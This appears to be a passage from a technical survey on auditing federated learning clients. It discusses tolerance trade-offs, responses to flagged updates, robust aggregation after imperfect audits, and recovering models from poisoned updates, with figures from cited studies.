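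A server can reduce false rejections by widening its tolerance, but an attacker can then hide larger changes. Suppose honest numerical differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. A tolerance of 2.58 units in either direction rejects 1% of honest results, while a tolerance of 3.89 rejects only 0.01%. The wider tolerance lowers an honest client's risk of being rejected at least once in 100 audits from 63% to 1%. But if an attacker adds a change of three units, the chance of catching it in one audit falls from 66% to 19%. A change of ten units would almost always fail under either tolerance, so widening barely reduces detection if harmful changes are much larger than honest differences.

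Whether a check can distinguish honest errors from attacks can depend on the number format. Jin and colleagues compared the errors from honest replay with the smallest changes that altered a model's output. When they checked the model's answers, these errors and changes often overlapped in size in BF16. When they did, no tolerance could catch the attacks without also rejecting many honest results. With 32-bit numbers, the honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, leaving a clear gap. When they checked training, they found a wide gap even in BF16, because successful attacks on the parameters required changes far larger than the replay errors. Where there is no gap, more precise arithmetic is better than a wider tolerance because it reduces false rejections without letting larger malicious changes pass.

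More precise arithmetic cannot reduce differences between clients' data, so audits that compare updates face a harder trade-off between catching malicious updates and accepting honest ones. In Sun and colleagues' tests, H-nobs caught 61% to 69% of malicious updates but rejected many honest updates from high-loss clients. BOBA, an earlier method that also models updates as mixtures of classes, rejected at most 5.6% of those honest updates but caught only 14% to 37% of malicious ones. FUSE caught 86% to 99.8% of malicious updates and rejected fewer of those honest updates than H-nobs, because it uses more information about what honest updates look like.

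Even with FUSE, a wider tolerance removed only some of the false rejections. One of its tests rejects an update whose estimated scale exceeds a set multiple of the median. Raising that multiple from 2 to 3 on MNIST lowered the false rejection rate from 5.7% to 4.1% and barely affected accuracy under attack, but raising it to 3.5 brought no further improvement. FUSE also has a quota of updates to reject each round. If its tests reject too few, it fills the quota with the remaining updates that fit its reference worst. With a quota of four and ten honest clients, it therefore discards four honest updates per round, whatever multiple the server chooses.

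## What the server does with flagged and accepted updates

No tolerance removes every error, so a server must expect to flag some honest clients and accept some false updates. The simplest policy is to discard every flagged update, but this loses good training when the flag is wrong. Even when the flag is right, the client's false numbers can stay in the average after the server discards its update.

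### Six responses to a flag

| Response | Real update, false report | Fabricated update | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the update | Safe, but wastes real training | Best response | Loses honest data |
| Reduce its weight | Leaves the false number in place | Lets some of the harm through | Limits the loss if the flag is wrong |
| Clip it | Limits the gain from a false step count, if done after the division | Limits its length but not its direction | Suits an update slightly over a norm limit |
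| Correct the count | Best response, if the server has a reliable count | Useless | Suits a mix-up between epochs and steps |
| Audit it again | Useful if the server doubts the evidence | Only delays exclusion | Best response |
| Ban the client | Only for repeated false reports | Only after confirmation | Too severe |

Exclusion, which OPFL uses, suits the fabricator, whose update contains no training worth saving. The under-reporter really ran ten steps and lied only by reporting one. If protected hardware recorded ten optimiser calls, the server can correct the reported count and keep the update. But a client that loses nothing when caught has no reason to stop lying, so the server should also record the correction or take part of the client's deposit.

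Without such a record, the server can use a norm limit to work out only the minimum number of steps. If one step can move the model by at most 0.01, an update of norm 0.6 took at least 60 steps. If the client claimed 50, dividing by 60 instead reduces the norm of the result from 0.012 to 0.01, the same as dividing by 50 and then clipping to 0.01. For sample counts, the server usually has no true number to substitute, as Shi and colleagues point out, so it has to use a cap or equal weights.

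When an audit gives a score instead of a clear verdict, the server can compromise by reducing an update's weight. In *FL-OA*, an outside organisation with clean reference data scores each update, and the server averages the updates, weighted by their scores. If nine updates score 1 and one scores 0.2, the low-scoring update gets 0.2/9.2, or about 2% of the weight instead of 10%. This lets both honest clients with unusual data and fabricators keep some influence. In this example, a fabricator could cancel the reduction by making its update five times as long, unless the server also limits length.

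A second audit helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. If two audits each reject 1% of honest updates independently, only 0.01% fail both. But repeating the same comparison on a client with unusual data will give the same wrong answer. If a comparison between clients flags an update, the server should replay that client's own batches. With 300 honest phones per round and a false rejection rate of 1%, the server replays about three honest updates per round instead of 300. Excluding only updates that fail both audits also means missing more attacks. If each audit independently catches 90% of false updates, only 81% fail both.

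A ban removes all of a client's future data, so one flag is weak grounds for it. If one flag were enough, a false rejection rate of 1% would get 63% of honest clients banned within 100 audits each. Requiring three flags lowers this to 8%, and requiring five lowers it to 0.3%, if the errors are independent. Requiring more flags also gives attackers more time. At an audit rate of 1%, a client that cheats in every round takes an average of 500 rounds to collect five flags. The server can shorten this by auditing a client more often after its first flag.

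### Removing the client's numbers along with its update

A false report can affect every client's influence, so deleting one update is not enough. In the example of ten equally weighted FedNova clients, nine truthfully report ten steps and one falsely claims 100. The server scales the whole average by the effective step total, which the false claim raises from 10 to 19. If the server removes that client's update but keeps the total at 19, it still multiplies each of the other nine updates by 1.9. Recalculating the total from the remaining nine clients brings it back to 10.

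If the server rejects an update but still counts that client's samples when weighting the others, the shared model moves less than it should. For example, if one client declares 9,000 samples and nine others declare 1,000 each, the nine together have half the weight. Removing the tenth client's update without recalculating the weights then moves the model only half as far as it should. If that client had declared 891,000 samples, the model would move only 1% as far. An attacker could therefore stall training by declaring a very large sample count and having its update rejected in every round.

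The server can avoid both errors by calculating three sums over accepted clients only:

N = Σ n_k, A = Σ n_k τ_k, B = Σ n_k Δ_k / τ_k

The server then adds A · B / N² to the shared model, which is FedNova's usual step for the accepted clients. The calculation uses no numbers from rejected clients.

The same applies to anything else the server derived from the full group, such as a cap on sample counts, a median distance or an outlier threshold. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) compares each client's model with the sum of all clients' models and excludes those whose direction differs too much. That sum includes the models about to be excluded, so a group of attackers can lower an honest client's score even if they are excluded too. A second pass that compares the honest client's model with the sum of the accepted models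 could show whether the client should be readmitted.

### Robust aggregation after an imperfect audit

Suppose 5 of 20 clients are poisoners, and an audit removes three of them along with two honest clients. Two of the remaining 15 clients are poisoners, so the poisoners' share falls from 25% to 13%. The audit helps because it removes a larger fraction of the poisoners (60%) than of the honest clients (13%).

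If the server removes a larger fraction of honest clients than of poisoners, the poisoners' share of the remaining clients rises. Khan and colleagues designed an attack that keeps malicious updates close to FLDetector's predictions. In one test on MNIST with 20 attackers among 100 clients, FLDetector missed all the attackers and flagged 45% of the 80 honest clients. Excluding the flagged clients would leave 44 honest clients and 20 attackers, raising the attackers' share from 20% to 31%.

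In the 20-client example, the server still needs robust aggregation against the two remaining poisoners, and it must choose how many values to trim. Before the audit, it could drop the five largest and five smallest values of each parameter and average the middle ten. After the audit, dropping five at each end would leave only 5 of the 15 values to average, while dropping two at each end would leave 11.

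Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyse this choice. Let n be the number of clients, f the number of attackers and f̂ the number of attackers that the rule is built to withstand. For a trimmed mean, f̂ is the number of values dropped at each end. When f̂ is at least f, they prove that no rule can guarantee a squared error below

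f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

times the variance of the honest updates. When f̂ is below f, the error can be unlimited.

| Clients | Poisoners | Values dropped at each end | Values averaged | Lower bound on worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, before the audit | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 15, after the audit | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 15, after the audit | 2 | 3 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 15, after the audit | 2 | 2 | 11 | 0.18 |
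| 15, after the audit | 2 | 0 | 15 | No limit on the error |

If the server keeps its old trimming setting, the bound is slightly worse than before the audit, even though the poisoned share has almost halved. The server benefits from the audit only if it also trims less.

The last row shows what happens if the server reduces trimming too far. A server that expected five poisoners and raised five flags might conclude that none remain, but two of its flags were wrong. If the audit never flags an honest client, the server can safely lower its estimate of the remaining poisoners by one per flag. Otherwise, it has to allow for false flags. With 15 honest clients and a measured false rejection rate of 13%, it should expect about two false flags, which leaves about two poisoners undetected. These are averages, and the actual number of poisoners left could be higher, so dropping three values at each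 end is safer than dropping two.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues show how unequal the two mistakes are. They divided CIFAR-10 among 16 clients and combined the clients' updates with a trimmed mean. They tested this with no attackers and with four that sent random numbers. The table gives the model's accuracy for very uneven and nearly even client data.

| Values dropped at each end | No attackers, very uneven | No attackers, nearly even | Four attackers, very uneven | Four attackers, nearly even |
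|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four attackers, dropping three values instead of four reduced accuracy to 11.5% on very uneven data, close to guessing among ten classes. Dropping five reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points. When the number of attackers is uncertain, the server should therefore trim slightly too much. These attackers sent random numbers, a crude attack that leaves extreme values, so trimming too little might do less harm against subtler attacks.

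Other rules may depend less on the estimated number of attackers. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that combines updates using a penalty that grows with distance and then stays constant, so moving an extreme update farther away gives it no more influence. The paper reports that the rule stays robust when the server has only an estimate of the number of attackers.

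### Audits when the server receives only a sum

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot simply drop a flagged client from the total. In the earlier example with the values 3 and 5, dropping the second client would leave the server with 43 instead of 3, because nothing would cancel the first client's mask.

The server also cannot request a new sum without the flagged client. The original sum was 8 and the new one would be 3, so subtraction would reveal the flagged client's value of 5. The verdict therefore has to come before the server learns any sum for that round.

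OPFL follows this order, since its committee audits hidden gradients before they enter the sum. With FedNova, each of the three sums above would also have to cover exactly the accepted clients. If the server left a rejected client out of the sum of updates but kept it in the sum of step counts, the 100-step error would return, and the server could not detect it from the totals.

Applying a robust rule is harder when the updates are hidden. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that medians, sorting and clustering depend on comparisons whose outcomes must stay secret. A normal program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but a program working on hidden numbers has to process every digit, because stopping early would reveal where they differ. Calculating with fractional numbers requires even more computation.

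Several systems accept this drawback. According to Lesaignoux and colleagues, BREA and ByzSecAgg run rules similar to Multi-Krum through secure multi-party computation, ShieldFL compares the directions of encrypted updates, and SEAR processes updates inside protected hardware. Their own system lets the server see every client's model but protects clients from a dishonest server. The server publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it excluded outliers and averaged the remaining models correctly. Average accuracy loss stayed below 4% in the tested settings, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes.

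The two designs also differ in who learns the verdict. OPFL reveals whether each client passed, which it must do before taking a deposit. Lesaignoux and colleagues hide even the number of exclusions from everyone but the server, because an attacker could use repeated verdicts to find the threshold. Secrecy makes sense for an audit based on similarity, but it prevents an honest client from learning that it was wrongly flagged and filing an appeal.

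### Flags raised after aggregation

Some audits take several rounds, and a server that audits only 1% of updates may accept many false ones before it catches the client sending them. Excluding that client protects future rounds but does not remove the effect of its earlier updates from the shared model.

The simplest repair is rollback, in which the server returns to a model it saved before the attack. However, *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server may not know when the attack began. If the client committed to its data and gradient in every round, and still has the data, the server could audit the client's earlier rounds and return to the model from before the first one that fails. It would have to check all of those rounds to be sure it had found the first failure, because a client can alternate between honest and false updates.

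The server can also subtract the client's past updates, but this overcorrects when later training has already reversed part of their effect. Suppose the correct value of a parameter is 0, an attacker pushes it to 1, and honest training then moves it a tenth of the way back to 0 in each round. After ten rounds it is at about 0.35. Subtracting the attacker's original change of 1 gives about −0.65, which is farther from 0 than 0.35 was. *FedTrident* (2026) subtracts a client's average past contributions and acknowledges that the result is approximate, with smaller errors when the server acts early.

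Training again from the start without the flagged clients avoids these errors, but every remaining client has to repeat its work. Cao and colleagues reduce that work by having the server estimate most of the updates. Their method, FedRecover, requires the server to store every shared model and every client's update during the original training. It then starts again from the initial model and estimates what each remaining client would send:

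estimated g_i(t) = stored g_i(t) + H_i(t) · (recovered w(t) − stored w(t))

The stored update g_i(t), written as a gradient, was correct for the poisoned model. The second term adjusts it for the recovered model, using an estimate H_i of the curvature of the client's loss. For example, a client may have sent 2 when the parameter was 4. If the recovered parameter is now 3.6 and the curvature is 0.5, the estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (3.6 − 4) = 1.8. FLDetector makes a similar prediction with a single curvature for all clients, but Cao and colleagues found that using a single curvature could leave the recovered model's accuracy close to that of random guessing. When the server uses federated averaging, FedRecover weights each estimate by the client's share of the data held by the clients that remain after the exclusion.

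Errors in the estimates accumulate, so the server still requests some real updates. By default, it does so in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five rounds. It also requests a real update from a client whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires 222 rounds of real training, or 11%.

In a test on MNIST, 40 of 100 clients planted a hidden trigger that worked on every test image. After recovery, the trigger worked on 1% of them, and the model misclassified 7% of ordinary images, the same as after full retraining. Clients did 88% less work than in full retraining. Reusing the stored updates without adjusting them required no work from clients but gave results close to guessing. *PDLRecover* (2025) also found that stored updates alone were not enough. Accuracy fell to about 75% even when the departing clients were honest.

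Khan and colleagues retested FedRecover on harder data and got weaker results. The recovered model reached 91% accuracy on MNIST, one percentage point below the original model, but fell short by 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, FedRecover used 40 rounds' worth of real updates and reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining for 40 rounds reached about 80%. They conclude that a server with a fast training algorithm may not need FedRecover.

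The two papers also differ on how well recovery works when the audit makes mistakes. Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover matched retraining even when the audit missed up to half of the attackers or flagged up to half of the honest clients, except when it missed 40% or more of the attackers under plain averaging. On FEMNIST, Khan and colleagues had the audit miss 30% of attackers and flag 30% of honest clients. The recovered model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack and 66% for the poisoned model. With both error rates at 50%, every client's accuracy after recovery was below the poisoned model's overall accuracy. The results differ partly because Cao and colleagues compare FedRecover with retraining that has the same audit errors, while Khan and colleagues compare it with training without an attack. In either case, the server should confirm a flag before it starts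 a recovery.

Storage is a further obstacle. FedRecover's tests needed up to 200 gigabytes, and Cao and colleagues estimate that a million clients training a small image network for 100 rounds each would need 100 terabytes. Stored updates are also a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server. Ordinary secure aggregation prevents the server from collecting individual updates. Khan and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for phones because phones take part too rarely to build up a history.

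Later methods try to store less:

- *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) keeps only selected rounds and the clients that contributed most to them. The server returns to a suitable earlier model and uses new updates to adjust the stored ones. If it stored none of an attacker's updates from a round, the method treats the attacker's effect on that round as negligible, which may not hold for a subtle attack.
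- *FedUP* (2025) needs only the clients' weights from the last round before recovery. The server removes the malicious influence by pruning the model, without help from clients, as long as attackers are a minority.
- *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) estimates the harm from each attacker's recent updates, exaggerates it using a small proxy dataset and subtracts the result from the shared model. The server therefore needs some suitable data of its own.
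- *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) divides training into windows and recovers within the window where the server detected the attack. Clients send real updates at the start of the window, at intervals and near its end.

The server doesn't always need to repair the model when it flags a client after accepting its updates. If the client was a free-rider that returned the model unchanged, it slowed training but added nothing harmful, so excluding it is probably enough. A hidden trigger, or a drop in accuracy that began after the client joined, is a stronger reason to repair the model.

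### Faithful training on poisoned data

Accepted updates need scrutiny too, because an audit of the training does not check whether the data are correct. Replay catches a change to the data only if the client makes it after committing to the data. For example, if a hospital commits to a scan with the label "tumour" and then trains with the label "healthy", the committee replays the step with the committed label and gets a different gradient. Su and colleagues tried this kind of label attack against OPFL, and it never succeeded.

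If the hospital changes the label to "healthy" before committing, the commitment contains the changed label, and both the hospital and the committee train on it. Their gradients match, so the update passes at any audit rate and with any tolerance. It would also pass a proof of training, though SLAPP's checks on data collection might reject it.

Forcing attackers to use committed data still limits what they can do. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, compare attackers that send anything they like with attackers that train faithfully on poisoned data. They study how much the final model can change when someone replaces a single honest sample. A model that changes a lot is likely to do worse on new data. For convex losses, a simpler case than neural networks, and a robust rule that averages the most consistent updates, the extra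 instability grows as follows, where f of n clients misbehave:

- poisoned data: f / (n − f)
- arbitrary updates: at least √(f / (n − 2f)), when f is at least a third of n

With 5 attackers among 15 clients, these expressions give 0.5 and 1, and with 7 attackers they give 0.88 and 2.6. The bounds leave out constant factors, so these figures show how the gap grows but not the exact harm. The proof does not establish the gap when fewer than a third of clients misbehave, but in simulations with 15 clients, arbitrary updates did more harm at every number of attackers from 1 to 7.

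The difference arises because a data poisoner has to choose its dataset before training, and its updates are still gradients of an ordinary loss. An attacker that sends arbitrary updates can watch the training and change its behaviour when it will do the most damage. An audit that makes clients commit to their data early prevents this. Boudou and colleagues conclude that cryptographic checks are useful but need to be combined with a robust learning rule.

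Data poisoning can still be severe. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) construct data points that produce a chosen harmful gradient. In a worst-case setting, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced neural networks to random guessing. A client that could commit to new data every round might use this method to make almost any harmful update pass replay. OPFL makes clients commit to their data before training starts, when they don't yet have the later models they would need to design it for. This should make the attack harder, but nobody appears to have tested it against such a commitment.

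### Combining audits with robust aggregation

Replay and a robust rule may be worth combining because they address different attacks. Replay can reject a fabricated update that looks ordinary, such as the recycled average of other clients' work. A trimmed mean can limit the effect of an extreme update from faithful training on poisoned data. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite evidence that filtering followed by a robust rule works particularly well against poisoning, but that evidence concerns similarity-based filters, not replay. Su and colleagues did not test OPFL with a robust rule, so the benefit of combining the two remains an inference.

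In Chen and colleagues' tests without attackers, dropping the four highest and four lowest values lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on very uneven data but by only about two on nearly even data. This suggests that if audits let the server trim less, they would help most in federations whose clients hold very different data. Where clients hold similar data, robust aggregation already loses little accuracy, so a resource-intensive audit would improve it less.

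Most of the harm falls on honest clients with unusual data. Suppose three of the 20 clients are hospitals that treat a rare disease, and one parameter matters only for that disease. The three hospitals send a change of 1 for this parameter and everyone else sends 0. A plain average gives 0.15, but dropping the five highest and five lowest values first gives 0. If the two honest clients that the audit wrongly removed are among these hospitals, only one of the 15 remaining clients sends a 1, and dropping just the highest and lowest values removes it. The shared model then learns nothing about the disease from the third hospital, even though that hospital passed its audit.

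The server cannot solve this problem by exempting clients that pass the check from trimming, because clients that train faithfully on poisoned data also pass. It can give flagged clients a second audit that does not depend on how closely they resemble other clients, and trim only as much as the remaining risk requires. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* sets a looser threshold for clients with small datasets, which would also help. But a client could claim to have a small dataset to get the looser threshold, so the server should also reduce that client's weight to match the size it declares.

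Overall accuracy can hide the loss of rare data. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from every CIFAR-10 class except one. Without an attack, the model's overall accuracy was 68%, but its average accuracy across classes was 52%. Under an attack on the trimmed mean, these fell to 48% and 27%. Only 4% of the defence papers they surveyed reported results for individual clients. A server that excludes or trims updates should therefore measure accuracy for each class and, where clients agree to test the model locally, for each client.
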